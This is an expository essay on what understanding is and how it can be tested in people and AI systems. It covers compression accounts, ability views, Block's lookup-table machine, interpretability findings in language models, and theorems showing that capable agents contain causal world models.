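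When D is past data, the choice of λ can determine whether the formula favours a rule or memorisation. Take again the 1,000 digits in which each digit usually repeats the last. The rule takes 20 bits to state and leaves 469 bits of surprisal. But someone could treat the whole 489-bit message as her "model", which would leave no surprisal. With λ = 1, the rule and the memorised message tie at 489. With λ = 0.5, the rule scores 479 and the memorised message about 245, which is the better score because lower is better, even though the memorised digits are useless for predicting the next 1,000. The same happens with any λ below 1, unless something else restricts what counts as a model.

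This is a problem for the advice to the ethnographer. She doesn't need a low λ to justify a complicated model, because with λ = 1 any extra detail is worth including if it saves more bits than it takes to state. Values above 1 do protect against memorising, as Queloz and Beckmann say, but at 27 or more even the 20-bit rule would score worse than leaving the digits as they are. No value of λ helps if the source of the data changes.

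Their main illustration is the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for two decades with unprecedented precision, but he could not use his records to predict where the planets would go next. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, that a line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that planets further from the Sun take longer to complete an orbit, by a fixed formula. With a few observations of Venus, Kepler could work out its later positions to within a small fraction of a degree. Astronomers can now describe an orbit with a few numbers, such as half the ellipse's longest diameter and how far it departs from a circle, instead of a thick book of coordinates.

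Kepler could not explain why the planets follow these laws. Isaac Newton derived them from more general laws of motion and gravitation, which also cover moons, comets, tides and falling objects. Newton's laws might save few bits over Kepler's if D contains only planetary positions, but they save far more if D includes the other phenomena too. The formula therefore favours models of wide scope if people apply it to many domains at once. Queloz and Beckmann accordingly call understanding deeper when the model is more compressed, more accurate about new data and applicable to a wider range of data.

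### What the five markers are supposed to reveal

The five markers correspond to different features of a good model:

- A principled explanation shows that the model is short. To give one, a person has to leave out incidental details and state the relations that matter, so L(M) must be low.
- An accurate prediction of new data shows that the model leaves little surprisal. Queloz and Beckmann regard this as the most direct evidence.
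- Success on hard, previously unseen cases shows that the model is not overfitted to familiar ones.
- Good answers to "what if" questions show that the model covers how things depend on each other, including in situations that never occur.
- Patterned errors show which assumptions the model makes. The formula d = ½gt² ignores air friction, so it overestimates how far an object falls, and the error grows with time. Someone without a model makes mistakes that are much harder to anticipate.

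Only the first of these is mainly about the model's length. A very long model could predict well, solve hard problems, handle counterfactuals and err in a regular way without anyone being able to state its principles. An examiner who insists on an explanation is therefore testing for a particular kind of model as well as for competence.

### The structure of what?

A zip program can shrink a chemistry textbook without any grasp of chemistry. Queloz and Beckmann also imagine a stenographer who copies Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. The copy would be much shorter, but it would not improve anyone's understanding of the planets. If understanding were just compression, it is hard to see why Kepler's version would be any better.

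They reply that every compression exploits some structure, and that one should ask where that structure lies. The zip program exploits repeated strings and common letters in the text, the stenographer exploits patterns in Brahe's notation, and Kepler exploited patterns in the motion of the planets. One can tell which structure a compression exploits by checking which new data it makes less surprising. The stenographer's shorthand would shorten another catalogue in the same notation, even one whose positions were all invented, but it would not help to predict where Venus will be. Kepler's laws would predict Venus's position whatever notation was used.

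In 1993 the philosopher Paul Humphreys used an example from logic to question whether greater unification always brings greater understanding. Logicians normally use several connectives, such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that one connective, the Sheffer stroke, is enough. It is written ↑ and read here as "not both". In 1917 Jean Nicod derived ordinary propositional logic from one axiom that contains only this connective. Yet hardly anyone would find it easier to reason with the stroke alone, since "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and "A if and only if B" can be written as (A ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)).

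Queloz and Beckmann consider the stroke a poor simplification for everyday reasoning, because it shortens the model but lengthens everything one wants to say with it. A rough count supports them. Ignoring brackets, "A or B" grows from three symbols to seven when written with the stroke. Defining "or" in terms of the stroke takes about 11 symbols, so the definition reduces the total length by the third use, and the shortest system overall keeps "or". For someone who studies logic itself, though, Sheffer's discovery is a real advance. The relevant structure therefore depends on the purpose, and patterns in a notation are sometimes worth understanding.

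Asking "the structure of what?" helps less when two models concern the same domain. The barometer in Friedman's example tracks a pattern in the weather, not in anyone's notation, but it doesn't explain the storm. Similarly, if one person believes that the tape comes from the machine that copies the last digit, and another believes that it comes from the machine that prints the position of a hidden switch, their models could be equally short, equally accurate about an undisturbed tape and equally wide in scope. The models would then be equally deep by the three standards above, although only one person could be right about how the tape works. The formula can separate the models if D includes the results of interventions, such as altering a digit. But someone has to choose to include those results, because the idea of compression doesn't require it.

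Queloz and Beckmann also disagree with Wilkenfeld less than the shadow metaphor suggests. His definition requires an accurate representation and a process for expanding it, and theirs still includes compression. Wilkenfeld's daughter knew only why he was late, so she had hardly anything to compress, and her case is as hard for their definition as for his. Their definition might also count a zip program as understanding strings of symbols. They accept that it has expectations about symbols in a modest sense, but not that it understands what the text is about.

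### Four pressures and four forms of understanding

Queloz and Beckmann identify four pressures on inner models. A model has to predict well, and its owner has to be able to store it and manipulate it in thought. She also has to demonstrate it to people who want quick evidence before they trust her, and transmit it to students in a limited amount of speech and writing. Storage and manipulation rule out overwhelmingly complicated models, but they do not require elegance. In their view, people favor a few general principles because these are easier to demonstrate and transmit. These social demands are a reason to give weight to L(M), in addition to the danger of overfitting.

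The form of understanding a model provides depends on how well the model meets the demands for simplicity and prediction. Queloz and Beckmann describe four forms, with gradual transitions between them.

| | Weak prediction | Strong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple model** | Schematic: a historian's general pattern of how wars break out | Elegant: Newton's laws |
| **Complicated model** | Nascent: Brahe's observations | Opaque: many large climate models and neural networks |

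The historian's pattern can't forecast the next war, but it can help her consider what would have happened if nobody had assassinated Archduke Ferdinand. A neural network may predict extremely well, but developers who train it only to predict have no reason to expect it to learn principles that anyone could state. Queloz and Beckmann therefore expect such training to produce opaque understanding.

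The Proxy Hypothesis implies that someone who relies on explanations to judge competence will tend to underrate an opaque model, which predicts well but can't be explained, and overrate a schematic one, which is easy to explain but predicts little. The proxy works best for elegant understanding, which combines brevity with accuracy.

### Do social demands make representations simpler?

Queloz and Beckmann base the social part of their argument on what the concept of understanding is for, and offer no experiments. Some evidence suggests that individuals already prefer simple models for their own purposes. *Building compressed causal models of the world*, by Kinney and Lombrozo, reports six studies with 2,364 participants in total. People were willing to give up detail in a causal claim if the detail made no difference to the decision at hand. For example, someone may need to know only whether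 a person smokes, not how many cigarettes a day.

The appeal of a simpler claim depended on what it left out. In *Evaluations of Causal Claims Reflect a Trade-Off Between Informativeness and Compression*, also by Kinney and Lombrozo, 450 people read about novel causal systems, such as an invented mushroom that often grows bumpy stems in mineral-rich soil. When bumpy stems were equally common in that soil with or without salt, participants rated the claim that left out the salt about as highly as the more detailed ones. They rated it lower when salt made a large difference. However, they were judging what to put in a summary, so the study doesn't distinguish what people prefer in their own model of a system from what they prefer to tell others.

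*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes a transmission chain in which each person reproduced an abstract drawing made by the previous one. When people could look at the drawing while they copied it, the drawings changed but stayed about as complex as the original. When they had to draw from memory, the drawings became steadily simpler, and their image files compressed to smaller and smaller sizes.

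Kirby and two colleagues had tried this earlier with invented languages. The first learner in each chain saw random labels for about half of 27 moving, coloured shapes and then labelled all 27. Those answers became the language for the next learner, and the process continued for ten generations. The languages became easier to learn, but mainly because they lost words. A language might stop distinguishing colours, for example, and some ended up with as few as two words for all 27 shapes.

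Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) combined learning with communication in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*. Pairs of participants learned labels for 12 pictures, which combined three shapes with four textures. They then played a game in which one player sent a label and the other tried to pick the right picture. One player's final labels became the language that the next pair learned. In these chains, the languages kept the distinctions between pictures and became compositional, which means that parts of a label had their own meanings. The beginning might give the shape and the ending the texture, so speakers needed only seven parts instead of 12 unrelated words. Someone who knows the parts can also name a combination she has never seen.

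In a comparison condition with no new learners, the same pair played throughout, and the labels remained mostly a list of unrelated words. Kirby and colleagues conclude that learning favours compressible languages, communication favours expressive ones, and compositional structure arises from the trade-off. The participants already spoke compositional languages, which might have influenced them, but simulated learners with a general preference for simplicity produced the same pattern.

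The results resemble the trade-off in the formula. A language with one word for all 12 pictures is as short as possible, but the listener still needs about 3.6 bits to identify the picture. A list of 12 unrelated words removes this uncertainty but takes longer to learn. The compositional language also removes it, using a set of rules that is shorter than the list.

New learners may not be necessary, though. Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019), in *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, had groups of four people talk in changing pairs about a growing set of things. Their languages also became compositional, although nobody new joined. Having three partners and constantly needing to name new things both make it hard to agree on a separate word for everything. The groups faced both difficulties at once, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed. Smith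 (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, adds that in the simulations from the 2015 study, structure could also emerge from communication alone if the speakers had seen little of the language beforehand.

These findings make it harder to separate transmission from storage. In the drawing chain, nobody had to teach anyone or earn anyone's trust. Each participant's memory may have simplified the picture only slightly, but these small changes accumulated along the chain. Transmission may therefore produce simple representations mostly by amplifying the limits of individual memory. Queloz and Beckmann treat those limits as a separate and weaker pressure.

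The experiments also did not test whether speakers of the compositional languages understood shapes or textures any better. And languages are conventions, so any shared labels will do, whereas a physicist can't adopt a law of motion just because it is easy to teach. The clearest lesson for explanations comes from the chains without communication, in which the languages became easy to learn by losing distinctions that a speaker might need. An explanation could likewise become popular by leaving things out if students only have to repeat it. They are more likely to notice what is missing if they also have to use the explanation, as the players had to use their language to find the right picture.

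## The views that understanding is an ability, or a matter of inner workings

People soon find out whether they understand an explanation when they have to use it rather than just repeat it. On the two views discussed so far, using it is a test for something else, either a short description that the person can expand or an inner model. Some philosophers think that being able to use the explanation is itself what understanding it consists of. Others think that even flawless performance doesn't show whether someone understands until we know what produces it.

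### Understanding as a set of abilities

A child may know that a sealed plastic bottle swelled because it stood in the sun, simply because her mother said so. The philosopher Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), lists six abilities that people have when they understand why something is so. Applied to the bottle, they are the abilities to:

- follow someone else's explanation of why the bottle swelled;
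- explain it in her own words;
- conclude, from the fact that the bottle is standing in the sun, that it will swell;
- draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, for example that a bottle in the fridge will shrink;
- give the right cause on hearing that the bottle swelled;
- give the right cause in a similar case, for example on finding a bottle with its sides sucked in.

Hills calls this combination "cognitive control". Several of the abilities are also markers, but she doesn't treat them as symptoms of something deeper. The list explains why being told a reason often isn't enough. The mother's remark lets the child name the cause but doesn't help the child with the bottle in the fridge.

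Henk de Regt applies a similar idea to scientific theories. In his view, scientists understand phenomena through theories that are intelligible to them, and a theory is intelligible to someone who can see its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas in a closed container as moving molecules can see that heating makes them move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often and the pressure rises. A student who can only put numbers into the gas equation may calculate the new pressure precisely and still fail this test. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, agrees that people often understand things in this non-symbolic way. A physicist catching a ball, for example, is probably not solving Newton's equations.

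Robert Brandom and Philipp Koralus go further, as Queloz and Beckmann report. Brandom holds that a student of mathematics should not wait for an "inner light" to come on, but should practise the moves until he has mastered the inferences. Koralus holds that competence is what is worth caring about in understanding, in people and machines alike. Brandom's claim is about what understanding is, but someone could accept Koralus's claim and still think that understanding is an inner state that matters only for its results.

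Chen and colleagues trace the view that understanding is an ability to Wittgenstein's idea that understanding a word is being able to use it, to behaviourism, and to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation.

Queloz and Beckmann again object that a brittle skill can have the same track record as a robust one. But an ability depends on what someone could do, which their track record may not show. A glass can be fragile even if nobody has ever dropped it, and one of two mechanics with identical records may be able to repair an engine that the other could not. Someone who holds the ability view can therefore accept everything Queloz and Beckmann say about track records. The remaining disagreement is about whether understanding involves anything beyond what the mechanics could do.

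### From a few performances to a general ability

If understanding is an ability, an examiner sees only a few exercises of it. Chen and colleagues regard inferring a general ability from observed performance as a major difficulty for the view. For example, a system that correctly predicts how objects fall in a vacuum might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum.

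Freeborn describes a simple case of this from 2018, in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small neural network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers as examples. The network succeeded with other nearby even numbers but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones. An examiner who had tried only even numbers would have credited it with an ability it didn't have.

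More tests help, within limits. If someone solves 50 problems in a row, and the problems are a random sample, we can be 95% confident that she fails on fewer than about 6% of problems of that kind. But we can't learn from the calculation which problems are of that kind. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) imagine a doctor who consults an AI model about a puzzling patient. The model scores 95% on a diagnostic test, but the doctor wants to know how it does on cases like this one. Which cases are like this one depends on the cause of the illness, which she is still trying to find out.

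Freeborn suggests testing whether a system's answers stay the same when someone changes features that shouldn't matter. A child who understands the bottle should give the same answer whatever colour the label is, but a different answer if the cap is off. This is a better test than asking more questions of the same kind. However, whoever designs it must already know that the cap matters and the label doesn't. Chen and colleagues ask whether such tests therefore rely on assumptions about inner representations, in which case the ability view and its rivals might converge in practice.

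Performance can also understate a system's ability, because the ability may appear only under the right conditions. Chen and colleagues see these difficulties as a reason to look inside the system. Knowing how it produces its answers gives some basis for predicting answers it has not yet given.

### Right answers from the wrong machinery

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits alone with a book of instructions. People outside pass him messages in Chinese, and he follows the book to produce replies that a Chinese speaker might have written. Searle concluded that the man does not understand Chinese, however good his replies are, and that a computer does not understand it merely by running a program.

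A common response to Searle's argument is that the whole system of man, room and book understands Chinese, even if the man does not. Freeborn's account allows for this, since an agent can have parts that understand nothing on their own. Searle's argument applies to every program, so it is little help in telling good inner workings from bad ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects the argument with a problem that Stevan Harnad raised in 1990, and compares a system that defines symbols only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Solving this problem would take some connection to the world rather than a better program. A language model might have such a connection through the people who wrote the text it learned from.

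Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. Block imagines programmers writing down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible, and storing them in a machine. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with those words and sends back the next line. Each time the judge replies, it finds one that begins with the whole exchange so far and again sends the next line. The list would be impossibly large, but Block's argument requires only that the machine be conceivable. It would converse sensibly for an hour on any subject, but Block held that all the intelligence on display would be the programmers'.

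Block's machine can answer anything the judge might ask within the hour, so further questions in that time would not expose a gap, as they could with Marcus's network. Someone who holds the ability view could reply that the machine would fail in the 61st minute, but Block could make its stored list longer. They could also accept that the machine understands, which few people will believe. A better reply is that the abilities Hills lists include drawing a conclusion, whereas the machine only retrieves a sentence that states one. I think this is right, but drawing a conclusion differs from retrieving one in how the answer is produced, so the reply gives up the idea that only performance matters.

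The example shows that one kind of machinery isn't enough for understanding. It doesn't show what kind would be.

### What to look for inside a language model

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, try to answer that question for existing systems. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Sceptics think such models roughly approximate Block's machine, relying on statistics about which words follow which. Beckmann and Queloz reply that we can infer little from the training task about how a network performs it, and that researchers can now examine the network's inner workings directly. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of internal evidence.

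The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, which means connecting different appearances of the same thing. The evidence for it is a "feature", a pattern of activity across many of the network's artificial neurons that stands for one thing or property. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses were all to that bridge. They then forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, and the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge when asked about its physical form. This step matters because a pattern could track the bridge without affecting anything the model does.

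The middle tier is understanding the state of the world, which means connecting features into facts and keeping track of them as they change. The main evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It never saw a board or the rules. Each move can flip several discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which discs are where. Even so, the model almost always proposed legal moves, including in the quarter of possible games that the researchers kept out of its training.

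To find out how, they trained "probes", small separate networks, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, while probes of an untrained network failed. Nanda and colleagues later found that much simpler probes also worked if the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Both teams also altered the internal board, for example by flipping a disc, and the model's moves were then legal on the altered board. In Li and colleagues' experiments this worked even for positions that could never arise in a game. If the model had only memorized which moves tend to follow others, these changes would not be expected to have this effect.

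Principled understanding is the highest tier, and the evidence for it is a "circuit", a part of the network that carries out a general procedure. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so that 55 + 71 = 126 gives 13. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it got nearly all the new ones right.

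By then the network was treating numbers as rotations. It turns a number a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number, and uses standard formulas for sines and cosines to add the angles for a and b. Each possible answer c then gets the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is 1 when c is correct. Going past 113 is no problem, because a full turn brings the angle back to where it started. One value of k is not enough, though. For 55 + 71, with k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, almost as much as 13. With k = 40 it scores only −0.61, but then 78 scores 0.998, although it scored −0.89 with k = 1. The network combines five values of k, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them.

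This network is almost the opposite of Block's machine, since it uses one procedure for all 12,769 possible sums. But it is tiny and has only one task. Beckmann and Queloz also cite circuits in large models, such as those for comparing numbers and breaking lines of text, but a circuit for one task is not evidence that a model understands anything else.

### Sound mechanisms next to shallow ones

Finding one good mechanism doesn't show that a model generally relies on it. Language models also repeat passages from their training text word for word and use crude statistics about short strings of words. Even Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves of a game. Nanda and colleagues suspect simpler rules of thumb are good enough by then. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we should ask which mechanism performs a particular task rather than whether language models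 as a class understand.

Freeborn thinks this mixture is typical of deep learning, and calls the result "fractured understanding". On his account, a system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate model of the target, the model tracks the property rather than merely memorising cases, stable links connect the model's parts to the target's, and the system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

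He argues that neural networks often meet these conditions, but usually with a patchwork of rules that each work in one region. Many patchworks fit the training data, so they are easy to find. Once a patchwork predicts well enough, further training does little to replace it. Nanda and colleagues' network switched to a general rule only because its training also penalised large internal weights, which favours simpler solutions.

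One of Freeborn's own experiments shows how much can depend on the designer. He trained two systems on some of Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The first fitted curves directly to the planet's position in the sky and reproduced the observations, but it contained no orbit. The second had Kepler's assumption of an elliptical orbit built in and only had to find the numbers describing that orbit. It estimated the orbit's eccentricity, which measures how far it departs from a circle, at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. The second system's inner workings are much better than the first's, but as Freeborn acknowledges, most of the insight came from Kepler.

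In *A Polyphonic Conception*, Queloz and Beckmann accept the mixture but reject the word "fractured", because it suggests that something has broken. They compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for each other. Many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer, and if one drops out, others may take over. This can make the system more reliable, but only if the mechanisms fail on different cases. If three mechanisms are each right 80% of the time and fail independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time, compared with 80% if they all fail on the same cases. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the mixture helps on each task.

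When a person explains something well, we expect her to predict and diagnose well too, because we assume the same understanding underlies all three. This inference is weaker for a language model, because different mechanisms may produce its explanations and its diagnoses.

### A model that nobody uses

Examining inner workings can also mislead, because a system may encode information without understanding it. Chen and colleagues describe someone who regularly misapplies Newton's law of gravitation. If a brain scan showed that her brain encoded the law correctly, we would still hesitate to say that she understood it. Probes likewise show only that information is present. Beckmann and Queloz note that someone with the right background knowledge could find jet streams in the numbers of a climate model that has no variable for them, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams.

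The network that learned modular addition is a real example. At various points in training, Nanda and colleagues tested its circuit with the rest of the network switched off, then did the reverse. The circuit, which carried out the right procedure, had formed while the network was still getting new sums wrong. The network's answers became reliable only as training removed the memorised material that had been interfering. Someone who judged by inner structure alone would therefore credit the network with understanding modular addition earlier than someone who judged by performance alone.

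Hybrid views require both a suitable model and its use. Chen and colleagues count Wilkenfeld's definition among them, because it requires a representation and a process that can expand it. Freeborn's fourth condition adds a similar requirement, and Queloz and Beckmann now require sound circuits that the system reliably uses and that control its output. On all these views, the network understood modular addition only once the circuit determined its answers. This seems the most sensible verdict, and it explains why experiments that alter a model's inner states are stronger evidence than probes.

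Anyone who holds a hybrid view still has to say who is using the model. Freeborn trained a network on points in and around a ring-shaped surface and found that, like the original, the surface it had learned had exactly one hole. He concludes that the system understands this fact. But the network only outputs a number for each point in space, and a separate program draws the surface and counts the holes. Freeborn mostly treats this program as part of the system, though in a footnote he calls the drawing step a tool of the human investigator. If the footnote is right, the investigator worked out the number of holes, and the system fails the fourth condition.

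### Where the four views part

The four views differ on whether someone could perform perfectly without understanding. On the ability view this is impossible, as long as "perfectly" covers everything the person could do and not just what she has done. On the other three it is possible, and Block's machine would be an example, because its list of conversations is hardly a short description of anything and the machine contains no model of the subjects of those conversations. Hybrid views also allow it, although they agree with the ability view that an unused model is not enough for understanding.

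The views also differ on what a marker of understanding has to separate. If understanding is compression or an inner model, a marker should separate those who have the short description or the model from those who don't. If it is an ability, a marker should separate a broad ability from a narrow one, such as a network's ability to repeat only even numbers. Block's machine, which takes its replies from a list, would pass any hour-long typed test for an inner model, so such tests can work only because no real person or machine has such a list.

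## Must an agent that copes with novelty have an inner model?

Block's machine needs no model of the subjects it discusses, because it only retrieves stored replies. In practice, though, a table of stored replies soon becomes too large to build, so a real system that copes with a wide variety of new questions must work out its answers somehow. Researchers have recently proved theorems that specify what such a system must have learned about its environment.

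### Tables too large to build

Searle argued that the man in the Chinese Room could memorise the book and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. This was his answer to people who said that the room as a whole understands Chinese. The computer scientist Hector Levesque tests this answer on a simpler room in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). A man who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to produce their sums by following a book.

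A book that listed every possible question with its answer would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, because there are 10¹⁰ ten-digit numbers, counting those that begin with zeros, and each question is a list of twenty. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A book that someone could use has to break the problem into steps. It could give the 100 sums of two single digits, with instructions for working through the columns and carrying, but a man who memorised that book would have learned to add. Another book could give the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers. Its user would still have to combine the entries, which is ordinary addition with ten-digit blocks in place of single digits.

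Levesque concludes that even this modest behaviour requires the appropriate mental qualities. Addition is an easy case, since anyone who manipulates the digits correctly is adding, whereas knowing Chinese also seems to involve knowing what the words refer to. The counting argument doesn't depend on this difference, and a single correct answer is practically conclusive evidence that a machine calculates. Suppose the machine has instead stored 10¹⁸ of the answers. A random list has a one in 10¹⁸² chance of being among them, and if the machine has to guess the total, its best guess will be right about once in 30 billion tries.

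The questions have to be unpredictable. If the machine's builder knows which 50 lists the examiner will use, the machine can pass with a table of 50 entries, just as the student who knew which theorem would come up could pass by memorising its proof.

Stuart Shieber, another computer scientist, calls memorisation the best argument against behavioural tests of intelligence (*In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence*, 2015). Some people think intelligence is a hidden cause of behaviour, which may be absent even when the behaviour is present, as a person can cough without having a cold. Others think it is an ability, like fluency in Italian, that nobody can fake for an hour. Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) tries to reconcile these views by arguing that a conversation can provide evidence about the hidden cause. It borrows the idea of an interactive proof from theoretical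 computer science, in which a questioner can become almost certain of something by asking a series of unpredictable questions, without proving it logically.

The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Suppose the judge makes one remark a minute, each chosen from ten possibilities. A one-hour test then has 10⁶⁰ possible courses, and each extra minute multiplies that number by ten. Block could imagine a list of any length, but a real machine would have limited space to store one. Shieber (2014), in *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, uses the radius of a memorising machine's store and the density of the information in it to calculate the longest test the machine could pass. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume by eight, which in the example with ten remarks would extend that test by less than a minute.

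Shieber claims only that Block's argument fails to show that passing the test is insufficient for intelligence, if we assume that the machine is physically possible. He doesn't claim that passing is sufficient. A small machine that converses well must compute its replies, but it might use a good model of the subject or a patchwork of crude rules about words. Similarly, we can't tell by counting whether a short program that predicts the tape has a model of the copying machine or of the hidden switch.

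### The good regulator and the rusty vent

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal models, because the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps sensing where the wall is doesn't need to store a map of it. A theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 seems to contradict this. Their paper was titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does for a room.

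Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the theorem is much weaker than its title. It establishes only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way rather than at random, and the response may be the same in every state. If a greenhouse stays at the steadiest temperature when its vent is always half open, then a vent stuck in that position would be an optimal regulator and, in Conant and Ashby's sense, a model of the greenhouse.

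The vent succeeds only because it has one task under one set of conditions. Recent theorems avoid trivial cases like this by assuming that an agent does well under many conditions or at many tasks.

### Adapting to interventions

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment whose variables affect one another. Someone may intervene on any variable, for example by fixing its value, or may choose at random among several interventions. The agent knows which intervention to expect but can't practise under the new conditions. Its regret is the gap between its average payoff and the best possible one. Richens and Everitt prove that if the regret is zero for all such interventions, an observer who knows the payoffs can almost always use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct the causes and effects that influence the payoffs, along with their probabilities.

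As an example, an agent bets on the next digit that one of the tape machines will print, without seeing the tape. A correct bet on 0 scores two points and a correct bet on 1 scores one. The experimenter wants to find p, the probability that the machine prints a 0 after someone has set the last digit to 0.

1. She picks another intervention, with a certain result, that makes the opposite bet better. Here she can force the next digit to be a 1.
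2. She tells the agent that a random device will set the last digit to 0 with probability q, and will otherwise force the next digit to be a 1. The agent then bets.
3. She repeats this with different values of q. The agent bets on 1 when q is small and on 0 when q is large, and she notes where it switches.
4. At the switching point the two bets are equally good. A bet on 0 earns 2pq points on average and a bet on 1 earns 1 − pq, so p = 1/(3q).

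With the copying machine, a perfect agent changes its bet at q = 0.37, so p is 0.9. With the hidden switch, it changes its bet at q = 0.67, so p is 0.5, because altering the tape doesn't affect the switch. If the experimenter sets the last digit to 1 instead, a similar procedure gives 0.1 for the copying machine and 0.5 for the hidden switch. The bets of an agent that copes with altered tapes therefore let her conclude that the last digit affects the next one only in the copying machine. She could not have learned this from the undisturbed tape.

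For larger networks, Richens and Everitt take one variable at a time, hold all the others fixed, and find which of them affect it. They start with the variables that directly affect the payoff and work backwards. If the agent is imperfect, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to its regret, as long as the regret is small, and the method may miss weak causal links. The method also fails in a few finely balanced environments. For example, if a variable affects the spread of the payoff but not its average, the agent has no need to model it.

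Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The treatment may have cured some diseases and caused side effects, and she can't experiment to find out what it did. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. Any medical AI system that could do as well would need to have learned the same causal relations. Neither the doctor nor the system could have learned them just by recording which symptoms accompany which diseases, since such records don't generally show what causes what.

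They also prove the converse. An agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to make good decisions under any such intervention, and small errors in the model cause only small regret. This supports the second step of the Proxy Hypothesis, from having a model to being competent. But the theorem ignores the difficulty of using that information to calculate the best decision. Most people who know the rules of chess play badly, for example, even though the rules are a complete model of how the pieces move.

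The result is also limited to decisions that do not influence the environment, such as bets and diagnoses. Treating a patient or driving a car does influence it, but Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such cases.

### Pursuing long goals

A later paper, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers agents that do change their environment. It uses the same environment throughout and varies the goals. This environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. Whenever the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state with a certain probability. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of these transition probabilities.

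A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete every step of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot achieves a goal 50% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 45% of the time.

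The method for extracting the model again relies on a switch between two options. Suppose a robot's gripper has an unknown probability P of lifting a slippery part on each attempt. The experimenter gives the robot a goal it can achieve either by pressing a green button and then lifting the part at most k times in 50 attempts, or by pressing a red button and then lifting it more than k times. If P is 0.5, the red button is almost certainly better when k is 10, and the green one when k is 40. The experimenter raises k one at a time and watches which button the robot presses first. If the robot switches from red to green at k = 25, she estimates that P is about 25/50.

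Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate is off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each attempt takes two sub-goals and pressing the button takes one, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. With 500 attempts, the depth is 1,001 and the error is at most about 0.024. The true error may be much smaller than these bounds. At depth 101, this robot must switch at exactly k = 25, because at k = 24 the green option has only 80% of the red option's chance of success, and the failure rate of δ = 0.1 requires at least 90%.

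Long goals can make up for frequent failure. A robot with δ = 0.9, which only has to achieve a tenth of the best possible success rate, still reveals P to within about 0.07 at depth 1,001. But goals of that length may not be enough for rare events. If P is 0.001 and δ is 0.1, the error at that depth can be as large as 0.0015, so the robot might not know that the event is possible.

An agent whose goals all concern the next step needs no model. A robot choosing between two grippers for its next attempt to lift a part only has to know which is more likely to succeed. It makes the same choice whether their success rates are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals places no limits on the transition probabilities, which are the chances that each action leads to each outcome. If all the actions had the same consequences, for example,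 every choice would be perfect whatever those consequences were.

One experiment tested the extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents were trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, and the transition probabilities were then estimated from their choices. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. The method worked well even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about the failure rate. However, these agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour but doesn't test whether an agent built without an explicit model would acquire one.

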